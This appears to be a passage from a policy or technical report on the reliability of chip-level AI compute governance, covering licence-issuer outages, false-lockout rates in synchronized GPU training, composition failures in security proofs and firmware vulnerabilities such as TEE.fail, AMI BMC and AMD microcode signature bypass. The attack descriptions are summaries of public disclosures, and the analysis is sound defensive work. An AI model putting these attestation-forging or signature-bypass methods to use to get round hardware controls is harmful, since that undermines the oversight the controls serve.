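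Licensing can also delay a hardware repair. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) analyses a South Korean cluster of 504 Nvidia B200 GPUs, for which Lablup supplied the management software. After technicians replaced some hardware, nobody renewed the GPU licences, so the affected nodes could not rejoin the pool. The training job could not get the 60 nodes it needed, and its automatic restarts failed for hours. Lablup attributes two outages, of 9.65 and 3.25 hours, to infrastructure problems and gives the licence failure as the explanation. The operators then switched to floating licences, which are not tied to a particular machine.

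These appear to have been ordinary commercial licences, so the case does not show how a regulator's system would perform, but it does show a problem with any licence tied to one device. In Petrie's firmware design, for example, a repair would not be complete until the replacement chip had its own licence. Owners could avoid the delay by keeping their spares licensed, if regulators allowed it.

### One chip in a synchronized job

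A single fault can set back an entire large training run because the chips work in sync. Each GPU processes part of the data, then they all exchange results before the next step begins. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) explain in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* that in most large systems every GPU must be healthy at the same time, and that one failure sends the whole job back to its last checkpoint.

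If each chip fails once in *T* days on average, independently of the others, a synchronized job on *N* chips fails about once in *T*/*N* days. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on communication between GPUs, gives the example of a job with 100,000 network links, which would stop within half an hour even if each link had a mean time to failure of five years.

The same division applies to false lockouts, in which a governance check stops a lawful chip by mistake. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 GPUs in 2024. With one false lockout per million chip-days, a job of that size would stop about every 61 days, and with ten per million, about every six days. On 100,000 chips, the intervals would be ten days and one day.

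The time lost to each stop depends on how quickly operators recover. On the South Korean cluster, operators who restarted training by hand had a median downtime of 3.3 hours. A lockout of that length every six days would take up about 2% of a job's time, and one every 61 days about 0.2%. Recovery would be faster with engineers who already knew how to handle lockouts, and might be much slower with engineers who had never seen one. Some of the cluster's manual recoveries took up to 53 hours because the failure came at night or on a weekend.

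Availability also matters if a job has no spare chips. When each of 16,384 chips is independently available 99.99% of the time, all of them are available at once only 19% of the time. At 99.96% availability per chip, the result for the chain of four checks, this falls to 0.14%. But on average fewer than two chips are missing in the first case and fewer than seven in the second, so a small reserve makes up for the shortage. If the same 0.01% of downtime came from one shared server, the job could run 99.99% of the time, but no reserve of chips would help during an outage.

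Throttling one chip in a synchronized job can be as disruptive as stopping it. If an expired licence cut one chip to 1% of its performance, as in the RAND scheme, the other chips would wait for it at every step and the whole job could slow almost as much. A slow chip is also harder to find than a dead one. Wan and colleagues report that explicit failures, which leave an error message, took about a minute to detect and two to 15 minutes to locate. A hung job might produce no log until a timeout of 30 or 60 minutes. A lawful owner may therefore prefer a chip that stops with a clear licence error to one that slows down silently.

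Newer training methods reduce the damage from isolated faults. Salpekar and colleagues divided a job into 10 to 20 replicas of thousands of GPUs each, so that when a failure takes one replica offline, the others continue. In a test with 98,000 GPUs, this cut the stall after a failure from ten minutes to three, and they calculate that it would raise productive time from 44% to 80%. The same method would limit the disruption from a single false lockout, but a fault that stopped chips in every replica would still halt the job.

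### When the licence issuer is down

An outage at the licence issuer is a shared fault, but it does not stop every chip at once, because chips with stored licences keep running until their own licences expire. *Modeling Common Cause Failure in Dynamic PRA* (2024), a paper on nuclear risk analysis, presents a model in which one cause makes components fail at different times. Analysts more often assume as a worst case that all the components fail at the start, which would be too pessimistic for these chips.

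Suppose that a licence lasts *L* days and a chip renews it when *m* days remain. In normal operation, the remaining validity falls from *L* to *m* and then jumps back to *L*. If chips renew on different dates, their remaining validity is spread evenly between *m* and *L*. An outage of *D* days stops every chip that had less than *D* days left when it began. No chip stops if *D* is at most *m*, and all of them stop if *D* is at least *L*. In between, the share that stops is

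(*D* − *m*) / (*L* − *m*)

With 30-day licences that chips renew when seven days remain, a ten-day outage stops 3/23 of them, or 13%.

| Length of issuer outage | Share of chips stopped by the end |
|---|---|
| 7 days or less | 0% |
| 10 days | 13% |
| 14 days | 30% |
| 21 days | 61% |
| 30 days or more | 100% |

These shares understate the harm to a synchronized job. Among 16,384 chips with evenly spread expiry dates, the first licence would lapse about two minutes after the seventh day ended. About 4.3% of the licences would lapse each day after that, so a reserve of 5% of the chips would keep the job running for roughly one more day. The job would be idle for most of days nine and ten, even though 87% of the chips still had valid licences.

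Renewal dates may also not be evenly spread. A company that switches on a new cluster in one day would probably license all its chips that day, so they would all renew together. A ten-day outage that began on a random date would then have a 13% chance of stopping the entire cluster, and would otherwise stop nothing. The average loss is the same as with evenly spread dates, but the owner of a single cluster could lose much more in a single outage. Owners could avoid this by staggering their first renewals, although a single training job could still be stopped by whichever licence expired first.

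This kind of event barely shows up in an annual average. With evenly spread dates, a ten-day outage causes an average of (*D* − *m*)²/(2(*L* − *m*)) days of downtime per chip, or 4.7 hours. One such outage a decade would average 28 minutes a year, about half the downtime of a single check at 99.99% availability. A regulator could truthfully report 99.995% availability over a decade in which thousands of chips had stopped for up to three days.

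When the issuer comes back online, it has a backlog of ten days' renewals, which in this example is 43% of the fleet. If it can sign twice its normal volume, it needs another ten days to catch up. Renewing the stopped chips first would get all of them running within three days, but only if the issuer could identify them.

### Failure rates of real clusters

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports the interruptions during 54 days of training Meta's largest open model of that year. The job stopped 466 times. Of these stops, 47 were planned, for reasons such as firmware upgrades, and 419 were unexpected, or about one every three hours. The job was still productive more than 90% of the time and needed significant manual intervention only three times.

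Meta's table of causes lists 148 faulty GPUs, 72 failures of GPU high-bandwidth memory, 54 software bugs and 35 faults in network switches or cables. The paper gives the share of faulty GPUs as 30.1% of the total, but 148 out of 419 is 35%.

Studies from 2025 and 2026 cover newer and larger systems. Wan and colleagues collected incidents from 778,135 training jobs at ByteDance over three months. Of the about 55,000 incidents in their table, 36% were errors in CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on GPUs, and 17% were deliberate restarts to change code or data. A three-month job on 9,600 GPUs was nevertheless productive for up to 97% of the time.

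Salpekar and colleagues describe a Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs that had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day and was productive 95% to 97% of the time. They classify 678 interruptions but don't say what period these cover. The main causes were GPU memory (23%) and devices on the PCIe connection inside the server (18%). Faulty GPU computation, formerly the top cause, had fallen to 7% after engineers fixed specific failure modes and isolated bad chips. A new governance mechanism that is unreliable at first might improve in the same way.

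| Source | GPUs | Period | Unexpected interruptions | Per million chip-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | Up to 16,384 | 54 days | 419 | About 470 |
| Salpekar and colleagues | About 32,000 | Not given | 678 | About 290, if a server holds eight GPUs |
| Lablup | 504 | 55 days | 17 | About 610 |

One false lockout per million chip-days would be hard to notice against these rates. It would have added about one interruption to the 419 in the Llama 3 run, and ten per million would have added about nine. The number of interruptions would have doubled only at a rate of hundreds per million.

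Failure rates also differ between clusters by much more than such an addition. *TrainMover* (2024) quotes another Meta figure, a mean time to failure of 7.9 hours for a job on 1,024 GPUs. That is about 3,000 failures per million chip-days, six times the Llama 3 rate. Failure rates in a single cluster of 16,000 GPUs can vary sevenfold over time, according to a measurement cited in *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism*.

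Small additions matter more on the largest clusters, which have less time between failures. Salpekar and colleagues give a rate of one failure every 18 minutes for a job on 100,000 GPUs. A synchronized restart took up to ten minutes, leaving as little as eight minutes of useful work, or 44% of the time. The failure rate is about 800 per million chip-days. If servers hold eight GPUs, this is well above the rate on their 32,000-GPU job, so extrapolating from a smaller cluster to a larger one is risky.

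None of these records has a category for governance checks. The closest measured equivalent is the GPU System Processor (GSP), a small processor on Nvidia's chips that starts up the GPU and takes over some of the driver's work. Like a licence check, it runs the manufacturer's firmware and can make the whole GPU unusable. Cui and colleagues found it the most vulnerable of the GPU hardware components they studied on Delta. Its errors came from firmware bugs or demanding workloads, and clearing them required rebooting the node. In one incident, emptying the node of jobs and rebooting it took 23 hours.

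The GSP caused 17 of the interruptions in the Llama 3 run, or about 19 per million chip-days. Lablup recorded one GSP failure, a rate of 36 per million, but a single failure is too few for a reliable estimate. On Delta, all 36 jobs that encountered a GSP error failed. That is about 50 failures per million chip-days across the 848 older GPUs in the study, although those GPUs were busy only about half the time. To keep false lockouts to one per million chip-days, governance code would therefore have to be roughly 20 to 50 times as reliable as the GSP. At the GSP's failure rate in the Llama 3 run, a job on 16,384 chips would stop about every three days.

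That comparison may overstate how often a licence check would fail, because the check would do far less than the GSP, which constantly handles requests from the driver. But operators can avoid GSP faults by turning the GSP off, and they could not turn off a mandatory check. Cui and colleagues report that Amazon's cloud division recommends turning off the GSP when stability matters more than performance.

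Salpekar and colleagues report that Meta's job on 32,000 GPUs also had a shared firmware fault, in which a bug in the solid-state drives' firmware put a growing number of them into read-only mode. Automated systems were able to detect and remove the affected servers because the drives did not all fail together.

### What nobody has measured

Published cluster data gives the time lost to a restart, the supply of spares and the background failure rate. Nobody has measured the false-lockout rate of a licence check, the share of lockouts that would need a new chip, the rate at which an honest owner's meter would report tampering, or how often a licence issuer would fail and for how long. The only figures for the fraction of faults that chips would share come from other industries.

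A trial could measure the false-lockout rate fairly quickly. If lockouts are independent, observing none in three million chip-days would show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below one per million chip-days. A company could reach that total by running 10,000 chips for 300 days.

Shared faults would take much longer to measure, because 10,000 chips with the same firmware and the same licence issuer provide only one test of what they share. By the same statistical rule, a year without a fleet-wide stoppage would show only that such stoppages happen less than about three times a year on average. Showing that they happen less than once a decade would take 30 years without one, regardless of the number of chips.

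## Formal results and laboratory findings on combining sound mechanisms

Testing would take decades to show that a governance stack almost never stops every chip at once. Engineers can also gain confidence by proving properties of a design before anyone builds it. Ideally they would only need to prove each layer sound separately, but this often doesn't guarantee that the whole stack is sound. Computer scientists have studied since the 1980s when it does. A composition failure is a flaw that appears only when mechanisms that are sound on their own are combined.

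### Secure parts that leak when connected

Much of the early theory concerned military computers that held secret and unclassified data on the same machine. Designers wanted these machines to have noninterference, which means that nothing a cleared ("High") user does can change what an uncleared ("Low") user sees. McCullough (1988), in *Noninterference and the composability of security properties*, showed that two systems that each have this property can lose it when connected. The result concerns a version of noninterference for systems that can respond to the same inputs in more than one way.

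A simpler example appears in *Multilevel Security*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*. A device takes two secret bits, *H*₁ and *H*₂, and combines them with a random bit *R* using XOR (written ⊕), an operation that gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they match. It sends the result to the Low user:

*L* = *H*₁ ⊕ *H*₂ ⊕ *R*

It also sends *R* to cleared users on a separate line, *H*₃, so that they can decrypt the message. This device is provably secure in isolation because *R* is random, which makes *L* equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the secrets are. But if an operator connects the output *H*₃ to the input *H*₂, then *H*₂ equals *R*, the two copies of *R* cancel, and *L* equals *H*₁, so the Low user can read the secret. The new cable runs from one High connection to another, so it breaks no obvious rule.

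Combined systems lose security properties because of feedback, in which a system's output returns to it as an input. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference is preserved when systems are combined without feedback, and gave a way to combine systems with feedback that also preserves it. *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets* (McLean, 1994) compared several related properties. Four of them are preserved when systems that have the property are connected in a chain, but only two are guaranteed to be preserved with feedback.

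| Property | Rough meaning | Survives a chain | Survives feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separability | Any possible High activity can occur alongside any possible Low activity | Yes | Yes |
| Noninference | Removing all High activity leaves a history that could have happened | Yes | Yes |
| Generalized noninterference | Any High inputs can occur alongside any possible Low activity | Yes | Depends on the system |
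| Generalized noninference | Removing the High inputs leaves a possible history, perhaps with different High outputs | Yes | Depends on the system |

A governance stack has several feedback loops. The meter's count determines when the chip needs a new licence, and the new licence refills the meter. If the regulator also requires an attestation before each renewal, the chip's permission to run depends on its firmware, and updating the firmware may require the chip to be able to run. The theorems mean that separate proofs for the meter, the licence check and the attestation would not be enough to show that the combination is sound, although they do not show that these loops will fail.

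Most of this theory is about leaks, whereas data-center owners worry more about stoppages. But McLean gives an example about availability, in which a system might have to guarantee that Low users' behaviour can never slow High users down. A data center would want a similar guarantee that a fault in someone else's licence could not delay its work. This guarantee belongs to the same family of properties, so designers likewise cannot assume that it will still hold when mechanisms are combined.

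A product can also lack these properties even when its specification has them. Suppose a specification lets a device show the Low user any bit at any time, regardless of what the High user does. A device that behaves this way leaks nothing. But a manufacturer could build a device that always copies the last High bit to the Low output, which would satisfy the specification while revealing the High user's bits. McLean uses an example of this kind to show that a functionally correct implementation of a secure design can be insecure.

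Certifying the parts separately has a similar weakness. An American evaluation scheme described in *Multilevel Security* generally allowed a computer rated B3 to handle either Unclassified to Secret data or Confidential to Top Secret data. It allowed no computer to handle both Unclassified and Top Secret data. Connecting two B3 computers at the levels they shared created a system that handled both, although each computer still complied with its own certificate.

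### When composition is safe

Some stronger properties do hold for a combined system whenever they hold for each of its parts. McCullough (1990) described one, called restrictiveness, in *A hookup theorem for multilevel security*. Canetti (2001), in *Universally Composable Security*, developed a much more general approach for cryptographic protocols, which are procedures in which several computers exchange messages to do a task securely.

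Canetti's method compares a real protocol with an ideal version of the task, in which everyone gives their inputs to a trustworthy party who returns the correct outputs. An outside program called the environment represents everything else happening on the network. It chooses the inputs, sees the outputs and can exchange information with the attacker at any time. The real protocol passes if, for every attacker on it, there is an attacker on the ideal version that makes the two cases look the same to any environment, except with negligible probability. An attacker can do no more harm to a protocol that passes than to the ideal version.

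Under the composition theorem, if engineers design a larger system around the ideal version and then replace that version with a real protocol that passes the test, the system behaves essentially as before. This holds even when many copies run at once and an attacker coordinates an attack on all of them. An earlier definition let the environment act only before and after a run, and some natural protocols that met it became insecure when just two copies ran at once.

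To use this theorem for a governance stack, designers would first have to write down the ideal version, including what lawful owners are entitled to. If the ideal version allowed an attacker to delay every licence for a month, a licensing protocol with the same weakness could still pass a security test. Canetti's framework can express guarantees about timeliness, but designers have to include them.

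The layers would also have to be separate, or the analysis would have to account for everything they share. Canetti leaves shared components to other papers, which extend the theory to cases such as several sessions using the same long-term key. Petrie's firmware design has this kind of sharing, because the manufacturer's firmware contains the regulator's public key and the record of used licences might occupy the same fuses as the firmware ratchet. Designers would therefore need the extended theory, or separate storage and keys for each layer.

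Many of these results also require something that everyone trusts from the start. Canetti, Lindell and colleagues (2002) showed how to carry out any joint computation in a universally composable way, however many participants are corrupt, but they rely on a common reference string, which is data that all participants trust was generated honestly. On an AI chip, the root of trust would play a comparable role. The theorem covers an owner who damages or reads that root of trust in a laboratory only if the model includes such an owner.

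### Encryption and authentication in the wrong order

One composition failure affected much of the web. It involved encryption, which hides a message, and a message authentication code (MAC), a short tag computed from the message and a secret key. The recipient recomputes the tag to check that nobody has changed the message. In 2001, three popular internet protocols combined the two in three different ways.

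| Protocol | Order | Safe with any secure encryption and any secure MAC? |
|---|---|---|
| SSL, the predecessor of TLS | Compute the tag, then encrypt the message and tag together | No |
| IPsec | Encrypt the message, then compute the tag on the encrypted text | Yes |
| SSH | Encrypt the message, compute the tag on the original and send both | No |

Of the three orders for combining encryption and authentication, only encrypting first and authenticating second works for every secure choice of the two parts. Bellare and Namprempre (2000), in *Authenticated Encryption*, analysed all three orders, either proving that a combination met a given definition of security or giving a counterexample. Krawczyk (2001), in *The Order of Encryption and Authentication for Protecting Communications*, asked whether each order protects messages on a network that an attacker controls.

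Krawczyk's counterexample uses an encryption method with perfect secrecy, meaning the encrypted text alone reveals nothing about the message. Before encryption, the sender replaces each 0 in the message with 00 and each 1 with either 01 or 10. The sender then combines these pairs with a random pad, so flipping a bit of the encrypted text flips the same bit in the decrypted pairs.

An attacker can learn the first bit of the message by flipping the first two bits of the encrypted text and watching whether the recipient accepts the result. If the original bit was 1, its encoding changes from 01 to 10 or the reverse. Both mean 1, so the message is unchanged, the tag is correct and the recipient accepts it. If the original bit was 0, its encoding changes from 00 to 11, which has no meaning, and the recipient rejects the message. An attacker could repeat this to recover a password that the user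 sends many times.

The MAC still works in this example, since the attacker never gets a false message accepted. The attack breaks secrecy, and Krawczyk remarks that adding the MAC in a sense makes things worse, because a failed authentication is easy to notice. Computing the tag on the encrypted text prevents the attack. Any change to that text is then rejected, whatever the message was, so the attacker learns nothing from the response.

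Krawczyk also proved that SSL's order is safe with two common types of encryption: stream ciphers and CBC, a mode that encrypts data in linked blocks. SSL normally used one of these, so the counterexample does not show that web traffic was insecure in 2001. But he warned that this safety was fragile, because changes that seem harmless for encryption alone could make the combination insecure.

The trouble in practice came from CBC's padding, which fills a message out to a whole number of blocks. TLS software checked the padding as well as the tag, whereas the recipient in Krawczyk's model simply accepts or rejects a message. An attack by the cryptographer Serge Vaudenay worked if the attacker could detect that the padding check had succeeded even though authentication then failed. ImperialViolet's *Lucky Thirteen attack on TLS CBC* (2013) explains that authenticating after encryption would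 have avoided this.

The developers of OpenSSL first responded by making the two error messages identical and sending them at the same time. A later revision of the TLS standard gave similar advice. But TLS still authenticated messages before encrypting them, and in *Lucky Thirteen*, AlFardan and Paterson (2013) recovered parts of encrypted messages from small differences in how long the software took to process them. Thirteen years after Krawczyk's proof, *Encrypt-then-MAC for Transport Layer Security (TLS) and Datagram Transport Layer Security (DTLS)* (Gutmann, 2014) gave TLS a way to negotiate the safer order, in which encryption comes first.

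This history supports part of the complexity argument, because the flaw lay in the combination and experts took years to remove it. It is weaker evidence about how often such flaws occur, because designers constantly combine sound mechanisms and researchers rarely write papers about the combinations that cause no trouble.

### BootHole and repairs that stopped machines

A security fix can also disable lawfully used machines. In July 2020 the security company Eclypsium disclosed BootHole, a flaw in GRUB, the program that starts many Linux systems. PCs with Secure Boot run only boot programs with a trusted signature, which GRUB had. But the signature did not cover GRUB's configuration file, and a bug in how GRUB read that file let someone with administrator rights take control before the operating system started.

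The signature check worked correctly, but a valid signature shows who approved a program, and an approved program can still be faulty. The bug was in a single component, so finding it required no theory of composition. Repairing it was harder because several organisations had to act in the right order. Linux distributors had to supply corrected boot programs, Microsoft had to sign some of them, and each machine then had to reject the old versions. A machine that rejected the old version before it had the new one would not start.

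Red Hat's first updates to fix the flaw left some computers running Red Hat Enterprise Linux and the related CentOS system unable to boot, an outage the flaw itself had not caused. A fault in the updated version of shim, a small signed program that loads GRUB, caused the failure. Red Hat advised customers to hold off on updating and issued corrected packages within days.

Revoking the old boot programs one by one also took up about 10 of the roughly 32 kilobytes that PC firmware typically sets aside for revocations. Linux developers and Microsoft responded with a scheme called SBAT, which gives each boot component a generation number and rejects any component below a minimum. This saves space because one new minimum can rule out many old versions. The scheme works much like the ratchet on an AI chip.

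SBAT then caused an outage of its own. In August 2024, a Windows security update raised the minimum to block vulnerable Linux boot programs. Microsoft had intended to skip computers with both Windows and Linux installed, but its detection missed some of them. Those computers could not start Linux and displayed a security policy violation error. Owners could recover by temporarily turning off Secure Boot and removing the new setting. Microsoft left the setting out of its September update and released a full fix in May 2025.

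These cases are closer to AI chips than the encryption example is, because they involve signed firmware, revocation and lawful owners who could not use their machines. But only a small share of computers was affected, and the owners controlled the hardware. The easiest remedy from 2024, turning off the check, would probably not be available for AI chips, because an owner who could do that to recover from a bad update could also do it to evade the rules.

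### The 2025 attestation findings

In 2025, three academic projects found ways to compromise attestation on Intel and AMD server processors that offer trusted execution environments. Battering RAM, from a group led by KU Leuven in Belgium, undermined the protection of data in memory and the attestation that depends on it. WireTap, by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, recovered an Intel attestation key, which would let an attacker forge reports that look genuine. TEE.fail, from some of the same researchers, obtained similar results on newer Intel and AMD systems with DDR5 memory.

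All three attacks required physical access to the server, but the equipment cost under $50 for Battering RAM and under $1,000 for the other two. The results show that someone in possession of a server could make a remote customer believe that a job was protected when it was not, but they do not show that a stranger could forge reports over the internet.

TEE.fail is the attack most relevant to AI chips because it also undermined Nvidia's confidential computing on GPUs. Nvidia's protection relies on the trusted execution environment of the server's main processor to connect a genuine GPU report to the customer's job. Once the researchers could forge that processor's attestation, a valid GPU report no longer proved that the job was running on a protected GPU, so they did not have to break the GPU's own signing key. This is a composition failure in the assurance, because a customer could draw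 a false conclusion from a sound GPU signature.

Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to resist physical attacks of this kind. Nvidia pointed to physical controls at data centers as a way to reduce the risk. These replies are reasonable for a cloud customer who trusts the data center's guards more than its software. They are much less reassuring for a regulator, because the party that might break the rules owns the building and employs the guards. The regulator would be relying on the products for protection that their makers do not claim to provide. The missing specification here is a common threat model, which would state which attackers every layer must withstand.

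The findings also imply a risk of outages. If a processor's attestation keys leaked, verifiers might stop accepting reports from every processor of that model or every machine with an old security version. Lawful owners would then fail attestation because someone else had compromised a different machine. On today's chips, they would lose access to some protected services, but if a stack required attestation for licence renewal, they might lose the use of their chips.

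### Conflicts between governance layers

Researchers mostly study the parts of a governance stack separately. In *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025) list verifying a chip's location, verifying its workloads, making hardware tamper-resistant and enforcing limits on its use as separate open problems. They caution that the aims behind some of these problems may conflict, and they don't expect one governance framework to use all the solutions. A framework that combined several solutions would need rules for how they interact.

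Ordinary software licensing has produced such a conflict. *Multilevel Security* describes what happened when a High user on a military system started a program that needed permission from a licence server. Because the server was now handling a High request, the operating system reclassified it as High and blocked Low users from reaching it. The licensing and the security rules both worked as designed, but together they locked out authorised users. Organisations could run two servers in breach of the licence terms, get a special server that handled all levels, or use the program at only one level.

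If the verifier's list of reference values for an AI chip lagged behind an urgent patch, the owners who patched fastest would be the first to fail attestation. The missing specification is a release order that requires the verifier to add the new values before anyone can install the patch, and to accept both the old and new versions during a stated changeover period. It should also name who is responsible if the list is late. Publishing a firmware fingerprint in advance would not reveal the vulnerability, so secrecy is no reason for delay. A regulator that insisted on reviewing every patch first would face a harder choice, because each day of review would leave lawful chips exposed.

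A reset could make a licence's clock and its usage meter disagree. Suppose a licence allows seven calendar days of use and a fixed number of clock cycles, and the power fails after two days. The battery-powered clock still shows five days remaining, but in Petrie's off-switch design a restart resets the usage allowance to zero. If the chip requires both readings to be positive, it halts. If it treats a mismatch as tampering, the owner might also face a penalty.

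The stack would need a specification that defines the chip's state after a reset and which reading takes precedence. Always choosing the stricter reading would make every power cut cause a licence outage, while always choosing the more generous one could let an owner gain time by restarting the chip. A regulator might allow a short period of use after a restart and limit how often a chip could receive it. The designers would still have to decide where the chip stores that limit and what happens if it is lost too.

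A power cut would reset all the chips in a building together, so the designers of the licensing service also need to know how many chips it must restart at once. In the off-switch design, 16,384 chips with 1,000 security blocks each would need about 16.4 million signatures. A fleet of a million such chips would normally require 23,000 signatures a second. A service working at that rate would take about 12 minutes to restart the building if it did nothing else. This delay is tolerable if the designers planned for it. If the service had little spare capacity, or the same power cut had broken its network connection, the building could be idle for much longer.

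Rollback protection could block recovery from a bad update, because it keeps owners from returning to the old version even if the new one crashes under heavy load. The manufacturer could re-sign the old code with a higher version number, but this would restore the security hole that the update had closed. The verifier would also have to approve new reference values before the chips could pass attestation.

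This case lacks both a rule for when the ratchet may advance and a recovery version that stays acceptable afterwards. Manufacturers could install an update first and advance the ratchet only after the new firmware had run without trouble for a set time. During that period, an owner could still go back to the vulnerable version to evade a check. Two weeks of exposure might be acceptable for an ordinary bug, but not for one that let anybody forge a licence, so the specification would have to treat urgent patches differently.

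### Joint specification, proof and fewer mechanisms

Defenders of a governance stack can answer that these conflicts are ordinary design errors that engineers can prevent. Tinto (1992), in *The Design and Evaluation of INFOSEC Systems*, a report from the US National Computer Security Center, makes a strong case for this view. Tinto argues that designers should begin with a policy for the whole system, divide responsibility for it among the parts, build and test each part against its share, and then check that the parts together enforce the policy. Tinto considers it a mistake to collect arbitrary parts first and then ask what security they provide together.

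This approach would resolve much of the trouble above. For example, a policy that no lawful chip may halt because of a late reference list would require designers to make someone responsible for updating the list on time. But Tinto acknowledges that people who specify secure systems often have to use products they already own. A governance stack would be in that position, because it would build on secure boot and attestation that manufacturers designed for customers, not regulators.

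Removing mechanisms also helps. Petrie's firmware design licenses a number of cycles instead of a period of time, so it needs no calendar clock that could disagree with its meter. Tinto similarly describes an ideal security check as one that nobody can bypass or tamper with and that is small enough to analyse and test. However, the parts that people must trust tend to grow. *Multilevel Security* reports that in military systems these parts often came to include an uncomfortably large share of the operating system, which raised the cost of evaluation and lowered confidence in the result.

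Checking a combination can be hard even when its parts are simple. In *The Complexity and Composability of Secure Interoperation*, Gong and Qian studied how to optimally connect systems with different access rules without breaking the security of any of them. They proved that most versions of this problem are NP-complete, so no known method stays fast in every case as the systems grow. They also found that designers can reduce the work by securing small groups of systems and then combining the groups. A few governance layers would probably have a manageable number of rules, but their connections to the rest of the chip could make the problem much larger.

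TLS 1.3, the 2018 version of the web encryption protocol, illustrates all three remedies. Its designers removed many old options, and they replaced the separate choice of encryption and MAC with only those methods that specify the two as a single operation. Researchers also analysed drafts of the standard with automated proof tools. In 2016 Cas Cremers and colleagues found that a proposed way for clients to prove their identity late in a session would have let an attacker impersonate a client when combined with the feature for resuming earlier sessions. Each feature had a reasonable purpose, and the working group changed the design before anyone deployed the combination.

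In 2019 Nir Drucker and Shay Gueron described Selfie, an attack on TLS 1.3 that earlier security proofs had not covered. It applies when two computers authenticate each other with a key they shared in advance. If a computer uses that key both as a client and as a server, an attacker can make it connect to itself instead of its partner without detecting the error. The proofs were correct for the situations they modeled, but they did not model a computer using the same key in both roles, which can happen in practice.

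A formal model of chip licensing would have to cover power cuts, staff who publish a list late and owners who open the hardware, as well as messages and keys. Even then, some failures would lie outside the protocol. Proving the revocation scheme correct would probably not have helped in the August 2024 case, because the affected computers applied the new minimum as designed. The error was in the software that decided which computers should receive it.

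## Vulnerability records of privileged firmware and drivers

No governance stack has a security record yet, but data centers already depend on code that does similar jobs in signature checks, management controllers, licence servers and usage monitors. Researchers have found serious flaws in all of these.

Some vulnerabilities leak data, some give an attacker control of a component, and some let an attacker disable it. A leak doesn't stop a chip by itself, so only the other two kinds can directly affect availability. CVSS, the standard scoring system for vulnerabilities, rates the harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability separately, and combines these ratings with the difficulty of the attack into a score out of ten.

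### Infineon's weak keys

Masaryk University's *ROCA* (2017) describes a flaw in a software library that the German chip maker Infineon supplied for its smartcards and security chips. The library generated weak RSA keys, so someone who knew only a device's public key could feasibly compute the private one. The flaw affected chips made as early as 2012 and became public in October 2017.

SecurityWeek reported that the flaw affected millions of products. Depending on the product, an attacker with the private key could impersonate the key's owner, decrypt messages or forge software signatures. CERT/CC, an American center that coordinates the handling of vulnerabilities, warned that trusted platform modules might use the library. These modules are small security chips that many PCs use as a root of trust.

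Microsoft, Google and several PC makers released updates, but updates cannot strengthen weak keys that devices have already generated. CERT-EU's *Security Advisory 2017-023* (2017) therefore recommended replacing the vulnerable keys and devices.

This flaw leaked secrets but did not directly stop any machine. On a governed chip, however, weak or leaked attestation keys could shut out lawful owners. If the chip derived its keys from a permanent secret, the owner might have to replace the chip.

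### Control below the operating system

Intel's Management Engine is a small computer built into many Intel systems that runs its own firmware outside the operating system's control. After outside researchers reported problems with it, Intel carried out a comprehensive security review and disclosed several flaws in November 2017. The disclosure covers versions 6 to 11 of the engine, so some of the faulty code had probably survived several generations of products.

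The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Intel® security update* (2017) lists processors affected by flaws in Intel's Management Engine and related firmware, from cheap laptop chips to Intel's main server line. According to Fortinet's *Intel-SA-00086 Security Review Cumulative Update*, an attacker might run code that neither the user nor the operating system could see, crash the machine, or impersonate the engine and so undermine attestation. Some of the flaws required local access, but Intel rated one as potentially exploitable over a network. Intel issued corrected firmware, which owners generally had to get from their machine's manufacturer.

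Servers have another component with similar authority, the baseboard management controller (BMC). Administrators use it to remotely restart a machine, install an operating system or update firmware. In March 2025 Eclypsium, which had also found BootHole, disclosed a flaw in MegaRAC, AMI's BMC software. The flaw let an attacker gain full administrative access without a password, and then brick components or keep a server restarting in a loop that its operator could not stop.

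Millions of devices contain AMI's controllers, and Nvidia is among the manufacturers that use them, according to SecurityWeek's *Critical AMI BMC Vulnerability Exposes Servers to Disruption, Takeover*. Eclypsium had confirmed the flaw only on equipment from HPE, Asus, ASRock and Lenovo. One of the HPE models, the Cray XD670, holds eight Nvidia GPUs. Eclypsium also found roughly 1,000 potentially vulnerable controllers exposed directly to the internet.

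It is unclear how long this flaw existed. In *Remotely Exploitable AMI Vulnerabilities Introduce Risk In Cloud Infrastructure Supply Chain*, Eclypsium explains that a patch fixed a similar flaw the company had disclosed in July 2023, but that a new one then appeared. If the patch introduced the new flaw, that flaw went unpublished for about 20 months.

Eclypsium knew of no attacks when it published, but on 25 June 2025 CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. Eclypsium's *A Historic First* calls it the first BMC flaw in the catalogue. The listing means someone had used the flaw, but not necessarily to disable servers. Eclypsium sells firmware security products, and its warning that a BMC compromise could threaten the existence of a company training AI models is speculative.

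### AMD's signature check

AMD's processors contain microcode, low-level code that determines how the processor carries out instructions. AMD can correct some faults by issuing new microcode, which the processor is supposed to accept only if AMD has signed it. Google researchers found that the signature check was weak enough for someone with administrator rights to load microcode that AMD had not signed. Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026) lists every generation of AMD's EPYC server processors from Zen 1 to Zen 5 as affected. AMD launched the first of these in 2017, so the weakness went unreported for about seven years.

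AMD rated the microcode signature verification flaw's potential harm to confidentiality and integrity as high and its potential harm to availability as none. An administrator can already switch a server off, so the flaw gives them little new power to disable it. The harm AMD describes falls on cloud customers, whose data would lose the protection of a trusted execution environment. AMD had received no reports of real attacks, according to MiTAC Computing's *AMD CPU Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (2025).

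Repair was slow even though AMD responded quickly. Google reported the problem on 25 September 2024 and AMD fixed it on 17 December, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD patches a critical microcode vulnerability affecting Zen 1 to Zen* (2025). The companies waited until 3 February 2025 to disclose the problem, to give customers time to install the fix. AMD planned to release the fix for its newest server processors in April. Thomas-Krenn's *Safety instructions for AMD SB-7033 CPU Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* dates AMD's second bulletin, on the underlying signature weakness, to 5 March. The server maker MiTAC published its own advisory 90 days later.

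The faulty loader is in the processor's read-only memory, so operating system updates alone are not enough. A complete fix requires a new BIOS, the start-up firmware that the server's manufacturer supplies.

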